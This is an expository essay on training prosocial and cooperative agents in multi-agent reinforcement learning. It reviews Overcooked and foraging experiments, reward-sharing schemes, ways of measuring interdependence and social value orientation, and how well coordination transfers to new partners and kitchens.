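Carroll, Shah and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and serve it. In a kitchen called Forced Coordination, one cook can reach only the onions and dishes, and the other can reach only the pots and the serving area. The first cook has to pass onions and dishes to the second across a counter. Neither can serve a soup alone, so their interdependence is obligate.

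Every soup also earns both players 20 points, no matter which of them serves it. Forced Coordination therefore combines joint action with shared reward, so if agents became helpful there, we could not tell from that kitchen alone which one made them helpful.

Level-based foraging makes it easier to separate them. In the version that *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes, agents and food items are scattered over a grid, and each has a number called its level. Agents can collect an item only if the levels of those trying at the same moment add up to at least the item's level. An agent that takes part receives

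(item's level × agent's level) / (total level of all items × total level of the agents collecting it)

If agents of levels 1 and 2 collect the only food item, which has level 3, they receive 1/3 and 2/3, and an agent that takes no part receives nothing. The designer can make the dependence obligate or facultative by changing the items' levels, without changing the reward formula. All the agents must take part if every item's level equals the sum of their levels, but each can feed itself if every item has level 1.

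Group size also affects how much agents depend on particular partners. *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a version with six agents, in which each item's level is the sum of the three lowest agent levels. No agent can collect food alone, but any three can together. Each agent therefore needs partners but has little stake in any particular one.

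In Leibo and colleagues' game Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey animal. When either touches it, every wolf within a certain distance, the capture radius, receives a reward. The reward is larger if both are there, on the reasoning that two wolves can better defend a carcass from scavengers. The reward functions make the wolves interdependent, but only facultatively, because a lone wolf can still make a rewarded catch. The wolves do not share reward in the sense used here, because a wolf gets nothing from a catch that its partner makes far away. If the designer cut the reward for a lone catch to zero, the wolves would depend on each other completely, even with the same transition function, because an agent that learns only from reward gains no more from an unrewarded catch than from failing to catch the prey.

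The wolves hunted together more often when the bonus for a joint catch was larger or the capture radius was wider. Sometimes they found each other first and then went after the prey, and sometimes one found the prey and waited for the other. Leibo and colleagues also paired wolves trained under conditions that favoured joint hunting with wolves trained under conditions that did not, and used the results to estimate a payoff table. Depending on the settings, the payoffs could form a Stag Hunt, a Prisoner's Dilemma or Chicken. As with the chimpanzees of Taï and Gombe, a group hunt is not necessarily a Stag Hunt.

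Joint action is also hard to learn, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that an agent happens to try. *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024) points out that in Forced Coordination, the cook at the pots can learn little until the other cook passes it ingredients, which rarely happens while both act at random. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) describes a similar difficulty in level-based foraging, where rewards are rare because agents must collect food at the same moment. According to the interdependence hypothesis, early humans first worked together while they still had other ways to eat, but agents that start in an obligate world have no such period to practise.

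### Paying a team for its results

The simplest kind of shared reward is a team reward, where every agent receives the same reward for what the team achieves. The agents then have no conflict of interests, but each has to learn which of its own actions helped, which is known as the credit-assignment problem.

*Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) describes two ways learning from a shared reward can go wrong. First, an agent that cannot see its teammates may receive a reward for something they did. If it happens to turn left just as a teammate scores out of sight, the algorithm makes turning left more likely. The second is the "lazy agent" problem. Suppose two footballers learn from the number of goals their team scores, and one becomes the better shot. The team does worse on average when the weaker player shoots, so the weaker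 player learns not to shoot and never improves. Trying harder would hurt the team in the short run, so this player, unlike a free rider, is not avoiding effort at the team's expense.

One remedy is to give each agent a difference reward, equal to the effect of its own action on the team's result. If the team scores 5 and would have scored 3 without the agent's action, the agent gets 2. But the designer often doesn't know what the team would have scored without that action.

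Sunehag and colleagues instead train the agents to divide the credit themselves, a method called value decomposition. Each agent has a neural network that estimates the value of its possible actions from what it has observed. During training, the program adds up the estimates for the actions the agents chose,

Q_team ≈ Q₁ + Q₂

and adjusts both networks to make the sum a better prediction of the team's future reward. As *Diversity Through Exclusion (DTE)* (2023) explains, an agent gets credit according to how well its situation and actions predict the team's return. After training, each agent can simply choose the action with the highest estimate of its own, because this also maximises the sum. In two-player maze tasks, value decomposition performed much better than a single controller for both agents, and much better than agents that learned separately from the team reward.

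However, the sum cannot represent joint control. In the Stag Hunt with hares worth 3, the team earns 8 if both agents hunt stag, 6 if both hunt hare and 3 if they choose differently. If the agents try all four combinations equally often, the best-fitting sum gives these outcomes values of 6, 4 and 5. Hunting stag together correctly ranks first, but choosing differently wrongly ranks above hunting hare together.

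A more basic limitation of team reward as training in prosociality is that an agent never has to give anything up for a teammate, because it has no separate payoff to lose.

### Weighting a partner's reward

Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, give each agent its own payoff and then blend it with its partner's:

U = (1 − α) × own reward + α × partner's reward

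At α = 0 the agent is selfish, and at α = 0.5 it weights both rewards equally. Equal weighting means w = 1 in the earlier notation, where w is the value of a partner's point relative to one's own.

In a two-player Stag Hunt, raising either player's α, the weight it gives to the other's payoff, provably widens the range of starting beliefs from which the pair will end up hunting together. A designer who controls only one of the agents can therefore gain by making it prosocial, even if they care only about that agent's payoff. In simulations of the simple game, one prosocial agent was almost as effective as two.

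Making only one agent prosocial was not enough in a more complicated version, the Markov Stag Hunt. Two agents move around a five-by-five grid, where a plant is worth 1 point. If both step onto the stag together they get 5 points each, but an agent that does so alone loses points. The stag moves towards whichever agent is closer, so an untrained agent usually runs into it while its partner is elsewhere, and even a prosocial agent learns to keep away from it. Making both agents prosocial worked better, because each then had a reason to join a partner that was about to lose points to the stag.

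Concern for others helped even less in a "weak-link" game, where five players choose how much effort to make and the lowest effort determines everyone's benefit. Groups coordinated poorly even when all five agents were prosocial, because each still had to be confident that the other four would make the effort.

A designer may not control the other agents' rewards. *Emergent Prosociality in Multiagent Games Through Gifting* describes an alternative that leaves agents selfish but lets them give some of their reward to one another. Gifting also made agents more likely to settle on the better outcome in risky coordination games.

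### Two agents that hunt alike

A prosocial weight and a worse outside option can have the same effect on a Stag Hunt. With Skyrms's payoffs, a selfish agent should hunt stag only if its partner is more than 75 percent likely to do so. Suppose that an agent adds w times its partner's payoff to its own, and that the partner hunts stag with probability p. The agent's two options are then worth

stag: 4(1 + w)p + 3w(1 − p)

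hare: 3p + 3(1 + w)(1 − p)

and stag is better when

p > 0.75/(1 + w)

If the designer leaves the agent selfish but cuts the value of a hare to h, hunting stag is better when p > h/4. Setting w = 1 in one case and h = 1.5 in the other gives the same threshold, 0.375.

Besides sharing a threshold, the two agents have proportional incentives. Hunting stag instead of hare gains the prosocial agent 8p − 3 and the selfish agent 4p − 1.5, exactly half as much for any p. If the learning algorithm rescales rewards, as many do, the two agents will learn the same things from the same hunts, and an observer could not tell them apart by their hunting alone.

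Suppose each agent can now give up 1 so that its partner receives 2. The prosocial agent counts both rewards, so it gains 2 − 1 = 1 and should give. The selfish agent just loses 1, unless its partner's health affects later hunts. A partner that turns up for the stag is worth 4 − 1.5 = 2.5 to it. If one hunt remains, giving benefits the selfish agent when it raises the partner's chance of turning up by more than 40 percentage points. If ten remain and the gift helps with all of them, the threshold falls to 4 percentage points.

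| | Prosocial agent, hare worth 3 | Selfish agent, hare worth 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Hunts stag if its partner's chance of doing so is above | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Gift with ten hunts left | Gives | Gives if it raises the partner's chance of turning up by over 4 points |
| Gift with one hunt left | Gives | Gives if it raises that chance by over 40 points |
| Gift after the last hunt | Gives | Keeps its point |

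The selfish agent has a larger stake in its partner when hares are worth less. If a hare were worth 3, a partner would add only 1 per hunt, and with only one hunt left, no gift could be worth making. But however little hares are worth, the stake is zero once the hunting is over.

The table shows the choices that would earn each agent the most reward. Agents that had only hunted would never have been rewarded or penalised for giving, so their first response to such an offer would depend on how they generalised from the hunt.

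### A partner's distress

In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) trained agents that had to keep their energy near a set level, as animals do. An agent's "drive" measures how far its energy is from that level, and its reward is how much the drive falls. In the simplest experiment, one agent controls all the food. At each step it either eats or passes food to a partner that cannot get any for itself. An agent with high energy that doesn't eat has a 10 percent chance of dropping to low energy, where it stays until it eats. If either agent has low energy for ten steps in a row, the episode ends for both.

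The agent with the food learned under four conditions. In one, it neither saw its partner's energy nor had any interest in it. In another, it could see its partner's energy. In a third, it could not see it, but half of its partner's drive was added to its own:

D = D_self + 0.5 × D_partner

The fourth condition combined the information with the coupling. Only coupled agents learned to share food, and their episodes lasted much longer. Seeing that a partner was hungry made no difference without the coupling. Coupled agents that could see their partner's energy passed food more selectively, when the partner needed it, while those that could not see it simply passed food often.

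The results were similar in a corridor, where agents had to carry the food, and in an open field, where injured agents could not move until their partners fed them. Yoshida and Man also made the agents infer a partner's energy from its outward expression. The agents learned to read their own expressions and applied the same method to their partner. In the corridor, coupled pairs with this training survived for 2,100 to 2,800 steps on average, compared with about 350 for uncoupled pairs.

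Yoshida and Man conclude that agents of this kind need the coupling to become prosocial. Their experiments show that the coupling is sufficient in these environments, but only weakly test whether it is necessary. A partner's death ended the episode, but apart from discounting, an uncoupled agent gained nothing by preventing this. It lost as much reward when its energy fell as it gained when its energy recovered, so a long life brought no more reward than a short one. In the open field, accidents also happened only while both agents could move, so a healthy agent could avoid injury by leaving its injured partner on the ground. Rewarding agents for each step they survived would be a fairer test of dependence.

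The coupled agent also resembles the hedonistic parent in the debate about altruism, because it feeds its partner to lower its own drive. Training might teach an agent to look away from its partner's expression if that also lowered its drive, but these agents could not look away.

### Rewards that other agents cannot see

Most social rewards depend on the partner's reward, which an agent could not observe outside a simulation. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) avoids this problem by having each agent learn a model of its own reward and apply it to what other agents do. The agent can then estimate what it would have earned in their place.

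They tested the method in three games. In Escape Room, the door opens only if enough agents pull a lever at the same time, and each agent that pulls it loses some reward. In Clean Up, apples grow only if some agents stop picking them and clean a river. In Commons Harvest, agents must leave enough apples on the trees for more to grow. The best agents of this kind collected more total reward than ordinary selfish learners in all three games. In Escape Room and Clean Up, they did as well as agents that received the others' true rewards. In Commons Harvest, the agents that received true rewards had a higher total, but almost all the extra apples went to one agent.

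The settings with the highest total reward often left one agent with almost nothing, because one agent had to pull the lever. Mohamed and colleagues therefore added a record of which agents had earned more in earlier episodes, and the agents then shared the lever-pulling. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022) had earlier combined concern for others' rewards with a preference for equal ones. Its agents earned more in total, and divided it more equally, than agents with only an aversion to inequality.

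Estimating a partner's reward from one's own works best when both want the same things. An agent that uses it with a partner whose needs differ will tend to give the partner what the agent itself would want.

Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, used human data to set the size of a social reward. Forty people had chosen between a safe payment and a gamble, sometimes on behalf of a partner too, and rated their happiness. Mehta and Shah estimated how much worse people felt about a partner's loss when their own choice had caused it, and penalised agents on the same scale for gambles that turned out badly for a partner. These agents chose the safe option 46 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for people and 10 percent for selfish agents.

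This is weak evidence that the human data provided the right weight. The estimate was 1.118 with a standard error of 7.39, which is compatible with no guilt, and Mehta and Shah trained each version only once. Agents also chose the safe option more often each time the penalty increased, so some weight not far above 1 would probably have matched the human rate, whether or not it came from human data. Even if this artificial guilt makes an agent more careful, it may not make the agent more generous, because the penalty applies only to harm that the agent's own gamble causes. An agent would incur no penalty for refusing to give up 1 to give its partner 2.

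### Free riders, cartels and the last hunt

Agents that help only because they need a partner will stop helping when they no longer need one, for example because the hunting is over, the hares have recovered or a replacement has arrived.

Shared reward can also encourage free riding. Suppose the six foragers split every item equally, although any three of them can collect the food, and each loses some reward for its own effort. Three could stand idle and do better than the three that worked. Level-based foraging prevents this when it rewards only the agents that help collect an item, or when the food requires all six. Joint action and shared reward can therefore work well together if the task requires every agent.

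A prosocial weight has a different weakness: a selfish partner can exploit it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent with w = 1 cooperates even if its partner is certain to defect, because cooperating lowers its own reward by 1 point and raises its partner's by 2. The partner then gets 3 points and the prosocial agent gets nothing. Peysakhovich and Lerer suggest strategies that cooperate only under certain conditions for games like this. They also note that adding other agents' rewards to an agent's own can make its reward noisier and slow its learning.

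Agents that care about each other's rewards can also harm outsiders. The payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma could describe two shops that each choose between keeping prices high and undercutting the other. If each shop puts a weight above 1/2 on the other's profit, neither is tempted to undercut, and customers pay more. Fatima, Jennings and Wooldridge (2024) connect research on social dilemmas with tacit collusion, in which pricing algorithms keep prices high without an explicit agreement. An agent that cannot work without its partner might similarly protect that partner whatever the partner does to others. To make agents considerate towards outsiders, a designer has to include the outsiders' outcomes in the reward or rely on the agents' concern for partners to spread to outsiders.

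## Measuring prosociality apart from coordination

A designer who hopes that agents' concern for their partners will spread to outsiders needs a way to detect that concern, and the team's score is a poor measure of it. Two cooks who can both reach everything in the kitchen may serve six soups because they help each other, because each makes three alone, or because one makes all six while the other stands idle. If the cooks share every reward, a cook that pursues only its own points has as much reason to pass an onion as one that cares about its partner. The designer therefore can't tell from the score how much the agents worked together, let alone whether either would help if doing so reduced its own reward.

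### Counting handovers

In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) offer a way to count how often agents rely on each other. They distinguish required cooperation, where the team cannot complete the task unless every member takes part, from optional cooperation, where one member could do it alone. Cooperation is required in Forced Coordination, the Overcooked kitchen with a counter between the onions and the pots. It is optional in another kitchen, Counter Circuit, where each cook can make soup alone but passing onions across the middle counter is more efficient.

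The measure describes each action by its preconditions (the facts that must hold before an agent can perform it) and its effects (the facts it changes). Two agents' actions are interdependent when an effect of one supplies a precondition of the other. For example, one cook puts an onion on the counter, and an onion must be there before the other can pick one up.

Biswas and colleagues count such a pair of actions as constructive interdependence only if it contributes to the goal and does not form a loop. The onion has to end up in the soup. The giver must not get it back in the same state, and the receiver must not have held it in that state before, so cooks cannot raise the count by passing one onion back and forth. (This rule can exclude real help. A nurse might hand over her medical kit to free her hands, then take it back to treat someone. That counts only if the researcher records the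 first handover as a change in the kit's state.)

They tested four agents, COLE, MEP, HSP and FCP, whose designers had trained them with varied simulated partners so that they could work with unfamiliar ones. Each agent first played with a copy of itself:

| Agent | Score, cooperation optional | Constructive interdependencies | Score, cooperation required | Constructive interdependencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
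| COLE | 120 | 10.23 | 200 | 30.43 |
| MEP | 100 | 1.05 | 140 | 29.5 |
| HSP | 120 | 1.82 | 100 | 22.87 |
| FCP | 60 | 0 | 80 | 16.0 |

In the optional kitchen, COLE and HSP had the same score, but COLE had more than five times as many constructive interdependencies. When the agents played with people, score and constructive interdependence correlated at 0.81 where cooperation was required and 0.19 where it was optional.

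The correlation is higher in Forced Coordination largely because the task requires handovers. Three onions and a dish have to cross the counter for every soup, which makes four handovers. Assuming a soup is worth 20 points, as in Carroll and colleagues' version, the teams with people averaged between 3.9 and 4.0 constructive interdependencies per soup, whichever agent they played with. The count therefore provides almost no information beyond the score. In the optional kitchen, the averages ranged from about 0.4 to 0.9 per soup. Only a task that makes cooperation optional can provide evidence about an agent's willingness to work with a partner.

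### Offers that agents ignore

Even there, a low count may mean that the agents never learned how to cooperate. Biswas and colleagues paired the agents with a scripted partner that kept putting onions on the counter in the optional kitchen. COLE ignored 89 percent of the onions, while HSP and FCP ignored all of them and scored zero with this partner. Selfishness cannot explain the zero scores, because using the onions would have earned HSP and FCP points. More likely, they had never learned what to do with an onion on the counter, since agents rarely try cooperative strategies in training when they can succeed without them.

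The agents ignored 37 to 41 percent of their human partners' offers where cooperation was required, compared with 70 to 98 percent where it was optional. These figures count as an offer every item that a person put down and the agent could pick up, though the person may sometimes only have wanted to free their hands.

In another experiment, Biswas and colleagues added 0.3 times the measure of constructive interdependence to the reward. Agents trained with three of the four methods then worked together more, and their scores stayed about the same. This may be a good way to train teammates, but an agent that earns points for handovers will make them whether or not it is more generally willing to help. Because the cooks share every reward, this measure can capture only coordination, and a test of concern for others would need payoffs that can conflict.

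### Ability profiles

Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, tried to infer agents' prosocial abilities from the results of a contest in Melting Pot, a collection of simulated worlds where agents meet unfamiliar players. The organisers tested entries from 23 teams in 51 held-back scenarios. They had labelled each scenario with any of 16 demands it made on an agent, such as reciprocity or forgiveness.

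Tešić and colleagues dropped many of these labels because they were duplicates or were not associated with lower scores. They reasoned that a demand should make a scenario harder. Seven demands remained: reciprocity, forgiveness, teaching, following conventions, time pressure, being a visitor, and one that the organisers called "prosocial newcomers".

For each entry, a statistical model then estimated seven abilities and a "base chance", which represents how well the entry does when a demand is absent. The model predicts the entry's score in a scenario, from 0 to 1, by multiplying seven factors, one for each demand. Each factor is the corresponding ability if the scenario includes that demand, and the base chance if it doesn't.

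One of Team 2's entries had a base chance of 0.853 and an ability of 0.351 for following conventions. One of Team 4's had 0.806 and 0.698. Their predicted scores are roughly:

| Scenario | Team 2's entry | Team 4's entry |
|---|---|---|
| None of the seven demands | 0.853⁷ = 0.33 | 0.806⁷ = 0.22 |
| Following conventions only | 0.853⁶ × 0.351 = 0.14 | 0.806⁶ × 0.698 = 0.19 |

Team 2's entry does better when a scenario has none of these demands and worse when the entry must follow a convention, so which entry wins a contest depends on the mix of scenarios.

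The contest's higher-scoring entries tended to have higher base chances, while some lower-scoring entries had higher estimates for reciprocity and following conventions. Team 1's three entries outscored many others, but their reciprocity estimates were only 0.41 to 0.42, well below most. The winning entry used a policy that its makers wrote by hand for particular worlds. Tešić and colleagues suspect that the leading entries gained much of their advantage in scenarios where cooperation was not beneficial.

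The profiles are better evidence that the total score is untrustworthy than of what any agent is like. Teaching and sanctioning appeared in exactly the same scenarios, so an agent that sanctions others could get a high estimate for teaching just as easily as one that teaches. The model also predicted some entries' scores poorly, and Tešić and colleagues interpreted only the profiles of entries for which it explained over a quarter of the variance. More importantly, its reciprocity estimate depends on how well an entry scores where reciprocity is useful, so a perfectly selfish agent that returned favours whenever that benefited it would get a high estimate.

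### Ability and propensity

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what a system can do from its propensities, or what it tends to do. More of a capability never makes success less likely, but a system can have too much or too little of a propensity. For example, too much risk aversion makes a system turn down good bets, and too little makes it accept bad ones.

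They recommend test questions that are easy to solve, so that a wrong answer reflects a tendency rather than a lack of skill. The questions should also vary in how much the system loses by following the tendency. Suppose a system that likes red has to choose whichever of two pots contains more money. If the red pot contains $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight preference for red could make it choose wrongly. If the blue pot contains $200, only a strong preference would. An experimenter could measure helpfulness in the same way, by increasing what the agent must give up to help until it stops helping.

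Helpfulness also has to be measured separately from a liking for teamwork. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides questions for 28 propensities, with cooperativeness, altruism and competitiveness as separate ones. Cooperativeness here means a drive to work jointly, and an agent can have too much of it. In one example, two workers should process 50 files each, but an over-cooperative worker takes on 90 to spare its partner and risks a crash. The ideal agent on this scale cooperates when joint work brings a better result and otherwise declines. A selfish agent could do the same, so doing well on the cooperativeness questions is not evidence of concern for others. The questions are also untested as measures. One language model wrote them, another rated them, and the published checks only compare the second model's ratings with the intended ones.

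### Social value orientation

Social value orientation, the weight that someone gives to other people's outcomes, is a more direct measure of concern. Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf (2011), in *Measuring Social Value Orientation*, introduced the slider measure, which has six main questions. Each offers nine ways to allocate points to oneself and another person. The result is an angle:

angle = arctan[(average given to other − 50) / (average kept − 50)]

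Someone who gives both people's points equal weight, and splits them evenly when the total is the same, averages 80 points for each person and scores 45°. Someone who always takes the most for himself averages 92.5 points for himself, and scores about 8° if he gives the other person the most whenever his own payoff is unaffected. Angles above 57.15° count as altruistic, those from 22.45° to 57.15° as prosocial, those from −12.04° to 22.45° as individualistic, and lower angles as competitive.

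The questions differ in how much the chooser must give up to be generous. In one, the chooser gets 85 points regardless and decides how many the other person gets, from 15 to 85. In another, raising the other person's payoff from 15 to 100 reduces the chooser's from 85 to 50. In a third, both payoffs rise together, so a low choice makes sense only for someone who wants to stay further ahead.

Engineers can also build an orientation into an agent as a motive. *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020) describes agents with a target angle, whose reward falls when the actual division of rewards departs from it. The angle that agents achieve is a poor measure of disposition, because two cooks who share every reward always achieve 45°, even if one never moves.

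Language models can answer the slider questions directly, but their answers depend on how the questions are presented. Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026) gave the questions to eight models in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*. With the options in the usual order, GPT-5.4 appeared self-interested when it chose as a participant and prosocial when it predicted what a participant would choose. Reversing the order of the options lowered the average angle across models.

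The angles also failed to predict how the models played the Centipede Game. In this game, two players take turns to either end the game by taking three-quarters of a growing pot or pass the decision to the other. But when the researchers gave a model a set of slider answers and told it to act accordingly, more prosocial answers generally made it less likely to take the pot. The models could act out an orientation that someone gave them, but their own answers were not good evidence that they had one. (The models had to answer without reasoning first, and three of the eight usually failed a test of whether they understood the game.)

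### A battery of tests

Observing what agents do when helping has a price avoids relying on their answers to questions. Suppose two foragers have learned to collect food in a world where every item takes both of them to lift, and each has earned reward only for its own share. An experimenter could then put them in these situations:

| Test | Example | What passing rules out |
|---|---|---|
| New partner | The other forager trained separately and moves differently | A routine that works only with the training partner |
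| New task | The partner is stuck behind a gate that the forager can open | Repeating the actions that earned reward in training |
| Optional help | The forager can now lift all the food it needs alone | Helping only because its own task requires it |
| Costly help | Opening the gate means missing an item of food | Helping only when it is free or pays at once |
| Unobserved help | Nobody can find out who opened the gate | Helping for a good reputation or a returned favour |
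| Partner no longer useful | The partner is about to leave for good | Protecting a stake in the partner |
| Outsider harmed by the team | The pair could get more food by shutting a third forager out | Concern that stops at the team |

The test in which the forager must give up food to help its partner can also show how much weight it gives to the partner's food. If the forager gives up one item when the partner gains 2 but not when the partner gains 1.5, the weight is between 1/2 and 2/3.

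A forager that leaves the gate shut may not know how to open it, or may not recognise that its partner is stuck. The experimenter should therefore check that the forager opens gates to get food for itself, and that it frees a trapped partner when rewarded for doing so. The second check should use a copy of the forager, so that the reward does not train the one under test. The experimenter should also run trials with nobody behind the gate, to check that the forager is not opening every gate it sees, whether or not a partner is trapped.

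An agent can succeed with a new partner through skill alone. In *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023) found that learning to respond to partners with different social value orientations made agents better with unfamiliar partners in some situations. Such an agent may adjust well to others but still refuse to give up anything for them.

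The tests for secrecy and departure are informative only if the forager can tell that the situation has changed. If its observations don't indicate whether it is being watched, it will behave the same in public and in private, and will pass even if it would act selfishly when it knew it was unwatched. The experimenter would first have to show that the forager responds to an audience, or to news of a departure, in some other situation where it benefits from doing so.

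Experimenters should test separately for harm to outsiders because concern for a partner can increase that harm, as with the two shops that keep prices high. They should let the forager choose to leave the gate open when doing so hurts the team, and check that it understands how shutting the gate affects the outsider.

A subject could pass each separate test for a different selfish reason. A forager might help a stranger who could be useful later, and help a departing partner because others are watching. Some trials should therefore combine the conditions, so that an unfamiliar partner who is about to leave needs an unfamiliar kind of help, and the subject can give it only in secret and by giving something up. A subject could fail a combined trial for many reasons, so the separate tests are needed too.

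To find out whether dependence made the foragers helpful, the experimenter would also have to test a control group trained in the same world but with food light enough for one forager to lift alone. If the control group helps just as much, needing a partner did not cause the helpfulness.

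## What agents trained on joint tasks carry over to new partners and tasks

An agent that has learned to work with one partner might also work well with others on the same task, cope with new tasks, or go on helping when the task no longer requires it. Researchers have studied new partners most. Agents cope badly with them when trained in the most obvious way, self-play, in which an agent practises with a copy of itself. Self-play has produced programs that do very well against human experts at games such as Go, but Carroll and colleagues argued in 2019 that cooperation is different, because an opponent's unexpected mistake helps the agent while a teammate's hurts them both.

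### Private conventions

In Coordination Ring, an Overcooked kitchen, two cooks move around a central counter and do well if both go in the same direction. Two copies of an agent soon settle on one direction and never practise the other. Carroll and colleagues noticed that these agents often collided with human partners and kept colliding until the human gave way. In a kitchen with two pots, the agents used only one. They waited for the human to deliver soup from it while the human was filling the other.

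Carroll and colleagues also trained agents alongside a model that imitated recorded human play. In a study with 60 people, these agents scored higher than self-play agents in three of five kitchens and about the same in the other two. The advantage was smaller than in simulation, perhaps because people worked out the self-play agents' habits and adjusted to them.

Self-play agents can also fail with each other. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) points out that agents trained with the same algorithm may be unable to cooperate if they started from different random settings. Pairing such agents is called cross-play. If half the agents in Coordination Ring learn to go clockwise and half anticlockwise, about half of all cross-play pairs will clash, although every agent does well with a copy of itself.

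### Practising with many partners

One remedy is to let an agent practise with partners that have different habits. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, call their version Fictitious Co-Play. It works like this:

1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play, so that they settle on different conventions.
2. Save a copy of each agent before training, at half its final score and at the end, which makes 96 partners of varying skill.
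3. Train a new agent with these partners while keeping the partners fixed. They cannot adapt to the new agent, so it has to adapt to them.

Strouse and colleagues then paired the new agent with partners it had not met. They also tested a version that had trained only with the fully trained partners. The table gives the average number of soups each pair delivered:

| New partner | Trained with all saved copies | Trained with final copies only |
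|---|---|---|
| Model of human play | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

Practice with unskilled partners clearly matters. But an agent that delivers 8.6 soups with an untrained partner must be doing most of the work itself, because the partner contributes very little. Part of what the agent has learned is how to work without help, which may be why Biswas and colleagues found that such an agent ignored every onion a partner offered it.

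In a study with 114 participants, teams that included a Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered the most soups, and participants preferred it to agents trained by the other methods. The agent used the two pots about as evenly as people did. It also moved more than the other agents in most kitchens, which suggests that it got stuck less often.

However, an agent that adapts well to how a partner works can still disregard what the partner wants, because its practice partners were all trying to earn the same reward. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a person who dislikes onions and cooks tomato soup, although onion soup is quicker to make. A Fictitious Co-Play agent, whose practice partners had all made onion soup, spoils the tomato soup. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not guarantee that an agent will act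 in line with its partner's preferences or welfare.

### Practising in many kitchens

Carroll and colleagues had suggested another remedy in 2019, which was to make a single agent work in arbitrary kitchens. The agent might then need more general ways of coordinating, and self-play might be good enough. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* by varying the environment while each agent still practised only with itself.

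Jha and colleagues began with a small game in which two agents start on opposite sides of a grid and earn reward when they stand on different green squares. Ordinary self-play agents learn a convention such as "red goes up, blue goes down", which fails with a partner that learned the opposite. The researchers instead changed the positions of the agents and the green squares at the start of each game. They withheld the original arrangement from training, then used it to test pairs of agents from separate training runs. These pairs scored 0.931, while responding perfectly to the partner would earn 0.955.

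When the squares keep moving, "go up" is no longer a useful rule. The agent has to learn something closer to "go to the square my partner isn't heading for", which also works with a new partner.

Jha and colleagues then wrote a program that could generate up to 1.16 × 10¹⁷ solvable Overcooked kitchens. They trained agents for three billion steps without using the five standard kitchens. In cross-play on those five, these agents outscored agents that had trained on them. The Fictitious Co-Play agents, which had trained with many partners but in only one kitchen, scored zero on 100 further kitchens that no agent had seen. They had apparently learned sequences of movements rather than how to make soup in any kitchen.

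A small amount of further training reduced this generality. Jha and colleagues trained copies of the agents for another 100 million steps in a single kitchen, about 3 percent of the length of their original training. The copies became better in that kitchen and worse in unfamiliar ones.

Eighty people also played with the agents in two of the withheld kitchens. Teams scored higher with the agents trained across many kitchens than with Fictitious Co-Play agents, but lower than with E3T agents, which had trained in those two kitchens with a partner that acted partly at random. But the agents trained across many kitchens collided with people least often, and people rated them as more adaptable, more enjoyable and less frustrating than the E3T agents.

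Jha and colleagues think the agents may have learned a general norm of avoiding collisions, and that following a person's poor strategy may have lowered their scores. Giving way like this is useful in a teammate, but it is not quite generosity when the reward is shared. It earns the agent more whenever it speeds up the team, and when it slows the team down, the human loses points too.

The experiments show that coordination can carry over to new kitchen layouts, but the rules and the reward stayed the same, and the agents still made soup. Moving to a new layout is a much smaller step than moving from cooking to a different kind of work, such as nursing.

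### Conventions that work everywhere

Agents still form some private conventions when their training environments vary. When Jha and colleagues gave their small game two pairs of squares, which created more ways to succeed, the agents' score with new partners on the original arrangement fell from 0.931 to 0.404. These agents still did better than agents trained by the other methods.

*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar weakness in a foraging task where two agents earn reward only if both go to the same one of two goals and stay there. Agents trained with copies of themselves across many arrangements coped with new goal locations but did worse with new partners. A convention such as "meet at the goal nearer the top" would explain this, because it works wherever the goals are but can fail with a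 partner that has learned to meet at the goal further left.

Zhang and colleagues therefore varied both partners and environments. They trained a set of agents by self-play, then trained a new agent with saved copies of six of them, using many environments in both stages. With new partners and new goal locations, agents that had practised only with themselves scored about half as much as the new agent.

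Jha and colleagues had tried something similar by making the practice partner act partly at random. The agents' average score in the five standard kitchens was 28, compared with 131 without this change. Zhang and colleagues added a second training task, in which the agent predicts what the world will look like one step later. To do this well, it has to predict what its partner will do. Removing this task lowered cross-play scores.

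In a study with 73 people, teams scored higher with the new agent than with any of five other agents. Participants also rated it more adaptable and less frustrating, and said it got in the way less often.

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, expose agents to a wide range of imperfect partners by blocking some states of the original environment to create virtual ones. They report that the agents also coordinate well with people. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes agents that receive their partner's focus of attention as a signal, much as people follow each other's gaze. Agents can use this signal to coordinate without having trained together.

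### From required help to optional help

No published study seems to have trained agents on tasks that required cooperation and then tested whether they would give something up to help a partner when cooperation was optional. The Overcooked experiments could not have tested this, because the cooks shared every reward, so one cook could not give up reward to help another.

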